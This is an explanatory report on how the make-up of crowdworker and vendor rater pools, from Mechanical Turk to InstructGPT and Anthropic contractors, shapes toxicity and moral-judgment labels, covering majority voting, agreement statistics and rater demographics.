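# How the make-up of a crowdworker pool shapes the labels its members agree on

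## How several people's judgments become one label

To build a filter for abusive comments, a company or research group collects thousands of comments, pays people to mark each one as toxic or not toxic, and trains a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) to reproduce their answers. It usually holds back some of the labeled comments to test the classifier. Researchers build datasets of moral judgments in much the same way, with people marking whether an act was wrong. The people who do the marking, also known as annotators, labelers or crowdworkers, are called *raters* here, and the things they judge are called *items*.

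Raters often disagree about offense, so most dataset makers ask several raters to label each item and then combine their answers into one label. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed 135 hate speech datasets in 36 languages and found that the most common method was a simple majority vote, used in 48 of them. In 27 datasets the makers called in extra raters to settle disputes, in eight they held meetings, and in nine they discarded the items that raters had disagreed on. The makers of 78 datasets gave no demographic information about their raters. This omission matters because a different group of raters might have reached a different majority.

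### One tweet, five raters

For *Agreeing to Disagree*, Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) collected English tweets about Covid-19, the US presidential election and the Black Lives Matter movement. They posted the labeling job on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people take on small paid tasks, and sought five native speakers from the United States to label each tweet offensive or not offensive. They give a tweet from 2020 as an example of a three-to-two split: "Should a thrown this clowns bike off the bridge!"

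Workers received the tweets in batches of five, each containing one tweet on which three expert linguists had already agreed. If a worker got that tweet wrong, the researchers discarded the batch, and at the end they removed everyone who had matched the linguists less than 70% of the time. Some tweets then had fewer than five judgments left, and the researchers dropped them from the dataset. The bicycle tweet kept all five of its judgments, which were split three to two.

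With five raters and two possible answers, the answer that gets at least three votes becomes the *majority label*. A 3–2 vote yields the same label as a 5–0 vote, so a classifier trained on the majority label learns nothing about the two raters who disagreed in a 3–2 vote. If the tweet is in the test set, a classifier that gives their answer is marked wrong. Wang and colleagues point out that this procedure assumes that a single true answer exists and is worth having, and that agreement among raters reveals it.

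Close votes were common in this dataset. Of its 10,753 tweets, about 43% got a unanimous verdict, 29% split four to one and 28% split three to two. Three-to-two splits were more common among the 3,368 tweets that the majority judged offensive, at 1,389, or 41%. Replacing one majority rater with someone who disagreed would have flipped the label on any of these. An ordinary sample would probably contain fewer such cases, because Leonardelli and colleagues sought out hard tweets. They first ran five classifiers over their collection, then selected equal numbers of tweets that split the classifiers three to two and tweets that the classifiers agreed on.

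A single label can also poorly reflect the views of a varied public. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) asked 17,280 people to rate 20 comments each. For comments that Perspective, a widely used toxicity scorer, rated 90% likely to be toxic, only half of the participants agreed that they were toxic.

### From a population to a label

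A label depends on three groups of people, each smaller than the one before. The *target population* is the people whose judgments the labels should represent, such as everyone who uses a platform. This group can be small. In a 2020 study of harassment aimed at women journalists, Arora and colleagues had women journalists do the labeling. The *pool* is all the raters who could get the job, and the *panel* is the few of them who judge a particular item. The label comes from the panel, which for the bicycle tweet was three people.

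Every step leaves some people out. Someone who reads Twitter every day but has no Mechanical Turk account never enters the pool. Someone with an account may skip a job that involves reading insults, or log on after the batches are gone. Most of the pool never sees the bicycle tweet, because the researchers wanted only five judgments on it. A few more people are removed by the hidden test tweets, and the final label does not reflect the judgments of the two who were outvoted.

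Survey researchers have long had names for these gaps. *TED-On* (2019), a guide to errors in research on online behavior, separates *coverage error*, which arises when the list of people one can reach does not match the target population, from *sampling error*, which comes from asking only some of the people on the list. Nonresponse adds a further gap when people refuse to answer. The classic case of bad coverage is the 1936 election poll by the American magazine *Literary Digest*, recounted in *balance* (2023), a paper on software for correcting skewed samples. The magazine's list matched the voters poorly, and its prediction failed.

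A larger sample reduces sampling error but not coverage error, because asking ten times as many people from the same list only gives a more exact account of what people on that list think. Likewise, a panel of fifty would describe the pool better than a panel of five, but it would not change the *composition error*, which is the gap between the pool's typical answer and the target population's that results from who is in the pool.

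Five people are a small sample even for describing the range of beliefs in the pool. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, estimate that capturing the spread of beliefs about an item takes dozens of raters, if not hundreds. One study they cite collected judgments from 641 people, but on only 15 posts. The other datasets of abusive language in their review typically had three or five raters per item.

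Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, came to a similar view while studying how to tell which of two models is better. They fitted statistical distributions to existing datasets, including the tweets of Leonardelli and colleagues, and simulated larger panels. For many common scoring methods, five to ten ratings per item were too few. On a fixed budget, it could be better to label fewer items and collect as many as 100 ratings on each. Their simulation doesn't account for who the raters are, so the results apply to the size of the panel but not to the make-up of the pool.

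### What an agreement coefficient measures

Dataset makers usually check how well their raters agree before they trust the labels. A plain percentage misleads, because two people who answered without reading anything would still agree some of the time, and quite often if both answered "not offensive" to most items. An *agreement coefficient* corrects for that. The best known, for two raters, is Cohen's kappa. Suppose raters A and B each judge the same 100 comments:

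| | B: offensive | B: not offensive |
|---|---|---|
| A: offensive | 20 | 10 |
| A: not offensive | 10 | 60 |

They give the same answer on 80 comments, so their observed agreement is 0.80. Each of them answers "offensive" 30% of the time. Two people answering at those rates by chance would both choose "offensive" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of the comments and both choose "not offensive" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which makes a chance agreement of 0.58. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance that the raters actually covered:

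κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less. Fleiss' kappa makes a similar correction for chance when there are more than two raters, and Krippendorff's alpha also works when some raters have not judged every item.

Researchers have no settled threshold for good agreement. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labeling projects. Most calculated agreement and tried to get it high because reviewers expect it, though several acknowledged that high agreement does not make labels correct. Harvey and colleagues explain that raters can agree because they share a misreading of the concept or bring the same flawed assumptions to it.

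Kappa is therefore a poor guide to whether a pool is balanced. If a second person who thinks exactly like A replaces rater B, kappa rises to 1, even though the comments are the same and nobody has learned how other readers would take them.

### Slips, unclear items and real differences

A 3–2 vote can have several causes. A rater may have clicked the wrong button. The tweet may not give enough context for raters to tell who the clown is, or whether the writer is joking with a friend. Or all five raters may have understood the tweet the same way but disagreed about whether it is offensive.

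More care from the raters fixes only the first of these. For the second, Harvey and colleagues distinguish instructions that leave the answer open from items that lack necessary information. The dataset maker can rewrite the instructions, but the items need more context or must be removed. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a post containing a reclaimed slur. Whether the post is hate speech depends on who wrote it, which a rater who sees only the text cannot know.

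Asking the same rater twice helps to show why raters disagree. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with invented raters. For "You're being ridiculous," one rater answers "offensive" both times and the other "not offensive" both times, so they have different standards for what is offensive. For "Oh, that's just perfect," both raters change their answers because the words alone don't make the tone clear. For "That's the dumbest thing I've ever heard," one rater answers "offensive" by mistake and later rejects that answer. Asking twice doesn't reveal the error of a rater who thinks sarcasm is offensive but regularly fails to notice it, because his answers are consistent even though they are wrong by his own standard.

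In their notation, the answer that rater *i* believes correct for item *j* is μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, where μⱼ is the population's shared reading and δᵢⱼ is the rater's lasting departure from it. The item's difficulty (βⱼ), the rater's habits across items (ρᵢ), and noise on the particular occasion (σᵢⱼₜ) also affect the answer the rater actually gives. This noise tends to cancel out over a large panel, but if most of a pool departs from the target population in the same direction, adding more raters from that pool will not cancel the departure.

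With only one round of votes, researchers can't tell a lasting difference in judgment from a slip, and they seldom run a second round. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-processing research reported such a check. Yet *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites work in which raters contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four tasks.

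Chew and colleagues analyzed a dataset in which four raters had judged whether one sentence follows from another and had reviewed the answers two months later. Whether errors varied mainly between items or between raters depended on whose judgment served as the standard. When the researchers counted every departure from the consensus as an error, errors varied more between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's scale) than between raters (0.30). When they counted only answers that raters themselves later rejected, errors varied more between raters (1.19) than between items (0.05). Four raters are too few to take the 1.19 as exact, and the task was not about offense.

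For offensive language, the evidence points mostly to real differences in judgment. According to Xu and Jurgens, Sandri and colleagues sorted disagreements into sloppiness, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity, and found that subjectivity was the main source. Leonardelli and colleagues read the tweets on which their own raters had split 3–2 and found missing context, anger at nobody in particular and many rhetorical questions. They concluded that the raters had mostly interpreted the tweets differently rather than done poor work, but they inferred this from the tweets without going back to the raters. Some of these tweets will be *divisive items*, on which two groups of careful raters tend to give different answers, so the make-up of the pool can decide the label.

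### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

Whether a real difference of opinion is a problem depends on what the labels are for. A social media company enforcing its content policy needs labels that follow the policy, whatever the raters think of it. Röttger and colleagues call this *prescriptive* labeling, in which the guidelines set out one belief and raters apply it. In *descriptive* labeling, raters report their own views, much as they would in a survey.

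To compare descriptive and prescriptive labeling, Röttger and colleagues recruited 60 Mechanical Turk workers in the United Kingdom, in three groups of 20 with equal numbers of men and women. All three groups judged the same 200 tweets, on which an earlier panel had split two to one. The descriptive group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and had detailed guidelines. The control group answered the prescriptive question with only a short definition.

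In the descriptive group, whose members gave their own opinions, average agreement was 73.9% and Fleiss' kappa was 0.20. In the prescriptive group, agreement was 93.7% and kappa was 0.78. The control group did no better than the descriptive group, with agreement of 72.5% and a kappa of 0.15. So the detailed guidelines produced the higher agreement, and asking about "criteria" without them did little.

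Pool composition matters most in descriptive labeling, where the data are the raters' own views and therefore depend on who the raters are. In prescriptive labeling, raters of different backgrounds who have learned the same rule should ideally give the same label, so the values in the dataset are largely those of whoever wrote the rule. Röttger and colleagues did not test this directly in their experiment, since they never changed the pool and recorded no demographics beyond age of majority, country and gender. They also warn that guidelines have gaps, which raters fill with their own judgment, and they recommend a diverse group of raters even for prescriptive work.

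Many datasets fall between the two kinds. The 200 tweets came from a well-known hate speech dataset whose makers gave raters a brief definition and an explanatory paragraph, much closer to what the control group saw than to full guidelines. Röttger and colleagues could not clearly assign that dataset to either kind. Labels made this way look like applications of a rule but probably contain a large share of opinion, so they depend on who is in the pool even if the dataset's makers did not intend to collect opinions.

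### Two senses of "bias"

Dataset makers often describe raters whose answers differ from the rest as biased. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) argue that this confuses two meanings of the word. In statistics, bias is the gap between the average value of an estimate and the true value. In ordinary speech, it is prejudice against a person or group. If dataset makers treat the average answer of a group of raters as the truth, then anyone far from that average is by definition biased in the statistical sense, but not necessarily prejudiced.

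Suppose ten raters score a post from 0 (harmless) to 4 (very toxic), and the post contains a slur that its targets have reclaimed and use among themselves. Eight raters from outside that group give it a 3. Two from inside the group recognize the usage and give it a 0. The average is 2.4, so the insiders are 2.4 points away from it and the outsiders only 0.6. Screening for biased raters by their distance from the average would flag the insiders. They are *minority raters*, meaning that they are few in the pool, regardless of how many such people there are in society.

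With eight insiders and two outsiders instead, the average falls to 0.6, even though everyone scores the post as before. The outsiders are now the ones 2.4 points away from the average.

Fleisig and colleagues add that when the dissenting rater knows the context better than the others, the average itself may reflect prejudice. A rater may also be far from the average because of prejudice or carelessness, and the distance alone cannot show the reason. Fleisig and colleagues cite interviews by Kapania and colleagues (2023) in which machine learning practitioners could not tell minority opinions from answers that didn't follow the instructions.

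## Who worked on Mechanical Turk and the platforms that replaced it

The raters who judged the bicycle tweet came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, which Amazon opened in 2005 and closed on September 30, 2026. It was named after an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine with a person hidden inside. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, called the service "artificial artificial intelligence" because it let a computer send people jobs that are easy for them but hard for software.

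Hitlin (2016) described Mechanical Turk in *Research in the Crowdsourcing Age, a Case Study*, a report for the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. Customers, called requesters, posted small tasks with a price and, if they wished, conditions on who could do them. Workers took the tasks first come, first served. Of the 2,123 batches of tasks Hitlin examined from one week in December 2015, 61% paid ten cents or less per task.

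Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers on July 30, 2026, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk*. A notice on the site's home page then announced, about five weeks ahead, that it would close permanently on September 30. Kauffman, who had relied on the site as a full-time job, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026) that most workers she came across heard the news from one another. Requesters can look up old transactions until January 28, 2027, according to AlternativeTo's *Amazon Mechanical Turk will permanently close on September 30, 2026* (2026), but they can't post new work.

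So nobody can have that pool relabel an old dataset, which affects Leonardelli and colleagues' tweet dataset and many other older collections of moral and toxicity judgments. Researchers can hire raters elsewhere to relabel the items, but if the new labels differ, they won't know whether the cause is the different pool or the years in between. Surveys of the people who worked on the site remain, most of them from 2020 or earlier. They help explain old labels but don't describe the workers a dataset maker could hire today.

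### From American workers to Indian workers and back

In Mechanical Turk's early years, Amazon paid cash only to workers with an American bank account and gave everyone else gift cards. Surveys from that time typically found that 70% to 80% of workers were in the United States. Amazon then began paying Indian workers in rupees. For *Demographics of Mechanical Turk* (2010), Ipeirotis paid 1,000 workers ten cents each to fill in a questionnaire in February 2010. The respondents came from 66 countries. His summary gives the shares as about 50% from the United States and 40% from India, but his table lists 46.8% and 34%. Ross and colleagues recorded the same shift in *Who Are the Crowdworkers?* (2010), from a mostly American workforce on moderate incomes to a more international one with many young, well-educated Indians.

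Most of the Americans Ipeirotis surveyed were women, while most of the Indians were men. More than half of the Indians reported a household income below $10,000 a year, and they were far more likely than the Americans to rely on Mechanical Turk as their main source of income.

By early 2016, most workers were in the United States again. Hitlin cites surveys from January and February of that year in which 80% of workers lived in the United States and 16% in India. The same job posted with no location restriction in 2010 and in 2016 would probably have drawn quite different raters, so the date of an old dataset is a clue to who labeled it.

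In the week that Hitlin examined, 19% of task batches were open only to people living in the United States, as were 39% of batches from academic requesters. The site was also available only in English. Restricting location makes sense for judging American insults, and it means that the relevant pool for many datasets is Mechanical Turk's US workers.

### Younger, better educated and more liberal

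In February 2016 Hitlin surveyed 3,370 American workers on the site and compared them with working adults in 2015 census data. The site's workers were younger, with 41% under 30 and 11% aged 50 or older, compared with 23% and 34% of working adults. This comparison leaves out most retired people, so the age gap with all American adults must have been wider.

The workers were also more educated than working adults overall. 51% had a college degree, compared with 36% of working adults. The gap was larger for people who had stopped at high school or earlier, who made up only 12% of the workers but 35% of working adults. A panel of five drawn from a pool like this would often include no one without some college education.

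The workers were 77% white, 6% Black and 6% Hispanic, while the working adults were 65% white, 11% Black and 16% Hispanic. The gap is smaller in later data from CloudResearch, a company that helped researchers run studies on the site. *Demographics of People on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Moss and Litman) uses the company's 2020 data and reports a racial mix close to that of the US population, with Black Americans slightly underrepresented. Part of the difference between the earlier and later figures may reflect a real change in the pool, since *Five Years of Mechanical Turk Data in Five Figures* (Moss, 2021) reports that the white share of American workers fell between 2016 and 2020. About 57% of the workers in the 2020 data were women, compared with just under 51% of the population.

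There is less evidence on politics. According to Moss, the share of workers who identified as Republicans rose slightly between 2016 and 2020, which brought the pool closer to the US population. Republicans must therefore have been underrepresented in 2016.

Two datasets of offensive language give a more direct picture because their raters reported their own political views. For the Social Bias Inference Corpus, Turk workers marked whether posts were offensive and wrote down the stereotypes the posts implied. *Everyone's Voice Matters* (2023) reports that 63% of these workers were liberal and 20% conservative. The dataset's own paper, *Social Bias Frames* (2019), reports that 82% were white and 4% Black. For the dataset in *COBRA Frames* (2023), the researchers sought a diverse group of raters in the United States and Canada. Of the 109 raters, 64 called themselves liberal, 21 conservative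 and 24 neutral.

Both pools had about three liberals for every conservative. The ratio may differ across the site as a whole, since these workers had chosen to read offensive posts for money. Those who labeled the second dataset were also drawn from the roughly one-third of 300 candidates who passed a qualifying test. But the ratio within each pool is what matters for these two datasets, because those workers supplied the labels.

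### Why these people took the work

Low pay probably accounts for some of the skew. Of the workers Hitlin asked about earnings, 52% made less than $5 an hour, when the federal minimum wage was $7.25. Few people with a full-time job and no spare hours would sign up for that pay. Ipeirotis attributes the large share of women among American workers to stay-at-home parents and unemployed or underemployed people. Kauffman started in 2015, when an illness forced her to work from home.

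Nearly three-quarters of workers aged 50 or over earned less than $5 an hour, compared with about half of those under 50. The low pay may have kept some older people away, though Hitlin surveyed only people who were still working on the platform.

Moss, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023) dispute the view that these workers had no other options. For *Is it ethical to use Mechanical Turk for behavioral research?*, they drew random samples from a list of active American workers and surveyed 4,094 people in total. The workers' finances resembled those of the general population, and they said they wouldn't give up the site's flexibility for a job that paid less than $25 an hour. All of the researchers were affiliated with CloudResearch, which had a commercial interest in the site's reputation, but they sampled better than Hitlin, who surveyed whoever answered his advertisement. If they are right,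 the site attracted people who valued control over their hours, and many of them were not poor.

Hitlin offered different workers between five cents and two dollars for his survey to see whether the reward changed who replied. It made only a minor difference, which suggests that a dataset maker would not have reached a much broader group by paying more for a single job.

The time a job was posted could also affect who worked on it. In 2015, workers completed the most task batches between about 2 p.m. and 9 p.m. U.S. Eastern time, and the fewest between 5 a.m. and 11 a.m. Popular tasks were gone within hours, and some workers signed up for email alerts so they could get to a favorite requester's jobs first. A labeling job posted in the early afternoon could therefore be finished before someone with a day job had seen it.

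Requesters then narrowed the group with tests and conditions on location, age or past record. Some admitted only workers with a history of approved work, which can also keep out people who disagree with the majority.

### A few regulars among half a million accounts

The World Bank estimated in 2015 that Mechanical Turk had about 500,000 registered workers worldwide. Far fewer were active. CloudResearch counted an average of 27,824 active American workers a month between 2016 and 2020, with nearly 6,000 new ones joining each month.

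These active workers were far from equally active. Moss, Rosenzweig and colleagues divided the American workers by how many tasks they had ever completed:

| Tasks completed | Share of workers |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | 35% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 37.4% |
| 1,000 to 5,000 | 16.4% |
| More than 5,000 | 11.3% |

In a group of 1,000 such workers, the 113 most experienced would have completed at least 565,000 tasks in total, at least 16 times as many as the 350 least experienced, who would have completed fewer than 35,000.

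Because the site gave tasks to whoever came first, regulars got a disproportionate share of new jobs. Moss, Rosenzweig and colleagues cite an earlier analysis which found that over 70% of active workers never got into studies that were open to everyone. The regulars were also unusually experienced. In a survey of 291 workers that Hitlin cites, the median respondent had taken part in about 300 academic studies, 20 of them in the previous week.

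The regulars also differed from the occasional workers in background. About a quarter of the workers in Hitlin's survey got all or most of their income from the site. Only 32% of this group had a college degree, compared with 58% of those who used the site to top up other income. They were also younger and lived in poorer households. If such workers supplied most of the labels in a dataset, the figure of 51% with a degree overstates how educated its raters were.

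Hitlin's survey has a similar weakness, because people who were on the site often were more likely to see it. Of his respondents, 63% said they worked there every day, whereas Ipeirotis had found in 2010 that most workers spent a day or less per week on the site. Some of that gap may come from real change over six years, but Hitlin's 2016 figures probably overrepresent frequent workers. This matters less to a dataset maker than to a labor economist, since frequent workers are the most likely to have done the labeling.

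### The 137 people behind Social Chemistry 101

*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020), a large dataset of moral judgments, has a fairly full record of its raters. Turk workers read one-line descriptions of everyday situations, taken from the advice column *Dear Abby*, two Reddit forums and a collection of short stories. They wrote rules of thumb that the situations brought to mind, such as "It's rude to run the blender at 5am." Workers then labeled the rules, including how many people would probably agree with each one and how much pressure they personally felt to act that way.

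Only 137 people produced 292,000 rules and 365,000 sets of labels, after a quiz and a trial period in which the researchers read everything they wrote. They averaged nearly 2,700 sets of labels each.

Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, later got more demographic detail on 100 of the raters from the dataset's creators, because the published version doesn't include demographics. These 100 people had labeled a special set of 400 rules, with 50 raters for each rule. The table compares both groups with Hitlin's figures for working adults in the United States.

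| | US working adults, 2015 | US Turk workers, 2016 | Social Chemistry, all 137 raters | Social Chemistry, 100 raters of the 400 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 47% | 49% | 55% | 56% |
| White | 65% | 77% | 89% | 83% |
| Black | 11% | 6% | 7% | 2% |
| College degree | 36% | 51% | 44% | 62% |
| Aged 50 or over | 34% | 11% | 15% at most | 11% |

The categories don't match perfectly. The first two columns exclude Hispanic people from the white and Black totals. The last column counts people of mixed race separately, and its higher figure for degrees may include graduate degrees that the column beside it leaves out. Even so, the raters were clearly whiter and younger than the American workforce, and whiter than Hitlin's sample of Turk workers. Extensive vetting ensured that they could follow the instructions but didn't make them more typical of the country.

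Forbes and colleagues say they were studying the norms of English-speaking cultures in North America, but all of the labels came from US residents. Some of the rules also concern people who were a minority of the raters. One of the 400 rules is that it is "dramatic to run to the doctor" whenever a child feels sick. Parents might judge that differently, but 64 of the 100 raters had no children.

The researchers had no direct measure of their raters' politics, so they used how each rater's home state had voted in the last four national elections. That is a weak guide to any one person's politics, because many people in every state vote against the majority, and the researchers can't say how many of the 137 raters were conservative. Raters from more Democratic states expected slightly more people to agree with the judgments they were shown, as did women and city dwellers.

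For the 400 special rules, a reader can see how 50 people answered. Most of the other rules had a single rater, so the label is one person's opinion, and another rater might well have answered differently. Galarnyk and colleagues calculated a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.03, slightly below what chance would produce, for the question of how many people would agree with each of the 400 rules.

These judgments were also used to train Delphi, a language model presented in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) that gives moral verdicts on short descriptions of behavior. For example, it classes mowing the lawn late at night as rude, but okay if you live in the middle of nowhere. Its training data contained 1.7 million judgments from existing datasets, including Social Chemistry 101. Delphi's makers described the project as diverse, but *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects that they gave no evidence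 that the crowdworkers differed in age, gender or background. Demographic records were available for the Social Chemistry workers, and they show a narrow group. The critics add that even full demographic records wouldn't settle how diverse the workers' moral views were. This is a fair point, since two people of different ages and races may judge everything alike.

### Raters who used language models

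In 2023 it became less certain that Turk workers' answers were their own. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers a dollar to summarize a medical paper's abstract in about 100 words. They trained a classifier to distinguish summaries that people had written before ChatGPT existed from ChatGPT's summaries of the same abstracts, then applied it to 46 new summaries by 44 workers.

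The classifier rated 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) as more likely than not to be machine-written, and 15 (33%) as at least 98% likely. The widely repeated range of 33% to 46% therefore comes from two different cutoffs and isn't a margin of error. With only 46 summaries, the uncertainty is larger, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two figures together run from 20% to 61%. Keystroke records showed that five workers typed their whole summary without pasting anything. The classifier labeled all five summaries as human, which gives the method some support.

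When the Indian newspaper Mint reported the site's closure, it cited this work as finding that up to 46% of Turk workers used AI models to complete tasks. That claim goes well beyond the evidence, which covers only one task, summarizing. The researchers chose it because it is tedious for people and easy for a language model, and they were unsure how far the result would extend to other work.

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues soon found similar behavior on Prolific, a platform that recruits participants for research. They asked 168 people there to summarize abstracts, and about a third of the summaries appeared to come from language models (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). In a second round with 720 people, the estimate was 28% without precautions. It fell to 16% when the researchers told people not to use language models and showed the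 abstract as an image, which made it harder to copy. Asking people afterward was unreliable. Only 11 of the 31 participants who left strong evidence of using a language model, such as leftover text from ChatGPT's web page, admitted it.

Neither experiment measured how often people use language models to label comments. Clicking "offensive" takes a second or two, so there is less to gain from asking a chatbot, although someone facing hundreds of comments might still automate the job. Older datasets don't have this problem. Workers labeled Social Chemistry 101 between November 2019 and May 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT came out.

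In newer datasets, the record of who was in the pool becomes unreliable when raters hand their work to a chatbot. A judgment attributed to a 60-year-old conservative woman might have come from a language model. If many raters do this, they may also appear to agree more than they really do. On Prolific, the summaries that the classifier marked as machine-written resembled one another more than the human ones did. Galarnyk and colleagues asked 11 language models the question about the 400 Social Chemistry rules and got alphas of 0.11 to 0.16, depending on how they worded it. Those alphas are low but higher than the human raters' −0.03, so a dataset maker who looked only at alpha could mistake the difference for an improvement.

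### Prolific and CloudResearch today

Many workers had left Mechanical Turk before it ended. Krista Pawloski, an organizer with the workers' group Turkopticon, told reporters that the site had been in decline and that people were moving to rival platforms. AI companies now tend to hire workers through specialized vendors such as Scale AI and Surge AI, while Prolific recruits people for both academic studies and AI developers.

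There is much less recent public information about these pools than the old surveys provided about Mechanical Turk, which Moss, Rosenzweig and colleagues thought might be the best-understood source of participants in the history of social science. Prolific's November 2026 announcement, *Majority of Survey Participants View AI Replacements with Skepticism*, reports a survey of 3,046 of its participants in 15 countries about AI-generated copies of participants. In the survey, 72% of respondents expected synthetic data to leave fewer studies for people like them. The announcement describes the participants as vetted and active but doesn't break them down by age, education or politics. CloudResearch's detailed figures cover American Turk workers up to 2020, so they don't describe the people it recruits now.

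The old skews may not have carried over to the newer platforms. In 2023, workers given the same kind of summarizing task pasted text for 89% of the summaries on Mechanical Turk and 53% on Prolific. Dataset makers who don't buy a sample matched to the national population are safest asking raters about themselves when they do the job, as Forbes and colleagues did, and publishing the answers with the labels.

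## Who works for data-labeling vendors, and how little is disclosed

On Mechanical Turk, a requester posted a job and accepted whichever eligible workers got there first. A data-labeling vendor such as Scale AI instead finds the workers, pays them and assigns them to a client's project. The client describes the people it needs and may test them before they start. The client can then train a stable group of raters, but the vendor decides which countries to recruit in and whom to accept. The client may know little about the pool beyond how well its members do the work.

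Some developers have recruited raters more directly. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI hired and trained their own raters for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* and built a website for them. Each rater had a profile, so the researchers could choose who labeled which items, which is hard when workers pick their own tasks. The researchers still relied on an optional, anonymous survey to learn about the raters' backgrounds. The respondents came from a range of countries and ethnic groups but were more likely to be white and American.

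These raters mostly read two or more language-model responses to the same request and choose the one they prefer or rank them. The company then trains a *reward model*, a program that predicts which response raters would prefer, and uses its scores to train the chatbot. When the request is abusive or the responses differ in how offensive they are, the ranking is also a judgment about morality or toxicity.

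### The contractors behind InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest account of a vendor-supplied pool. It covers the roughly 40 contractors hired through Scale AI and Upwork, a freelance marketplace, to label data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The contractors ranked responses and marked whether each one denigrated a protected class, gave harmful advice or expressed a moral judgment. About 7% of the prompts used to train the reward model contained sensitive content, and only about 1% asked for a moral judgment.

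Applicants took a test with four parts:

1. The researchers labeled a set of prompts and responses as sensitive or not, then measured how often each applicant agreed with them. "Sensitive" covered anything likely to cause strong negative feelings, including toxic, sexual and political material.
2. Applicants ranked several responses to the same prompt, and the researchers measured how closely these rankings matched their own.
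3. Applicants wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7.
4. Applicants named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement on the first two parts and a score of 6 on the third, but made the final choice subjectively. A careful applicant who found different things offensive would have scored lower on the first part. The fourth part, meant to broaden the group, asked applicants what they felt able to recognize, because OpenAI couldn't legally hire by demographic criteria. This is a weaker guarantee than having members of each group in the pool, since people can be confident about a community they barely know.

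Only 19 contractors, fewer than half of the team, answered the demographic survey. About 22% (four people) were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe had one respondent each. Three-quarters of respondents were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a degree. At least 96% of the project's prompts were in English, so many of these contractors were outside the United States judging English text.

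Ouyang and colleagues also checked whether their test had selected an unusual group. They hired more workers from the same vendors without testing them and kept their answers out of the training data. These workers had similar preferences to the tested contractors and agreed with one another slightly more often (77% versus 73%). The researchers also divided the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of preferences from the contractors they were trained on and 69.6% from the group left out.

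So the test probably didn't distort the overall rankings much, although a difference confined to offensive material could have gone unnoticed among the many ordinary requests. Neither check could detect a skew shared by all the workers the two vendors supplied.

### Anthropic's raters in 2022

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers regularly sent high-priority work to about 30 "select" workers. Roughly half came from Upwork, and the rest were American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk who had Amazon's "Masters" qualification. A larger general group of American Mechanical Turk workers mostly did *red-teaming*, or trying to provoke a model into saying harmful things.

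The table compares these two groups with the InstructGPT contractors, using the answers to each company's survey.

| | InstructGPT contractors | Anthropic select workers | Anthropic general workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who answered | 19 | 28 | 115 |
| Women | 44% | 46% | 52% |
| White | 32% | 68% | 82% |
| Under 35 | 74% | 46% | 25% |
| Under 45 | 84% | 89% | 59% |
| College degree or higher | 89% | 71% | 64% |

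*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a review of AI companies' documents, describes Anthropic's raters as living only in the United States and as 68% white. The 68% applies only to the select workers. The general workers were considerably whiter and older. Most workers in each of the three pools had degrees, but the pools differed greatly in nationality and age, so "vendor workers" or "crowdworkers" is a poor description of who did the labeling.

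Even this table counts people, not the labels they supplied. Among the select workers, the Turk half produced 80–85% of the comparisons in a typical week, partly because pay per task encouraged them to work quickly. Suppose each half had 14 people, 19 of the 28 were white, and the Turk half supplied 80% of the comparisons, with each person in a half supplying the same number. White raters would have supplied about 87% of the comparisons if all 14 Turk workers were white, but about 49% if all 14 Upwork workers were white. Anthropic's survey was anonymous and its results combined the two halves, so an outsider can't tell which figure is closer to the truth.

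*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes 324 American crowdworkers, almost all from Mechanical Turk. It reports that 79% were white, compared with 75.8% of Americans in census estimates, and 66% had a degree, compared with 32.9%. Of the 143 select and general workers in the other paper, 113 were white and 94 had a degree, which gives the same percentages. Both papers therefore seem to use the same survey, and if so, fewer than half of the 324 workers answered it.

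The racial skew was probably larger than three percentage points. The census figure includes Hispanic people who identify as white, while Anthropic listed Hispanic as a separate category. Only two of the 143 respondents (1.4%) chose that category, whereas Hispanic people made up 16% of the working adults in Hitlin's comparison.

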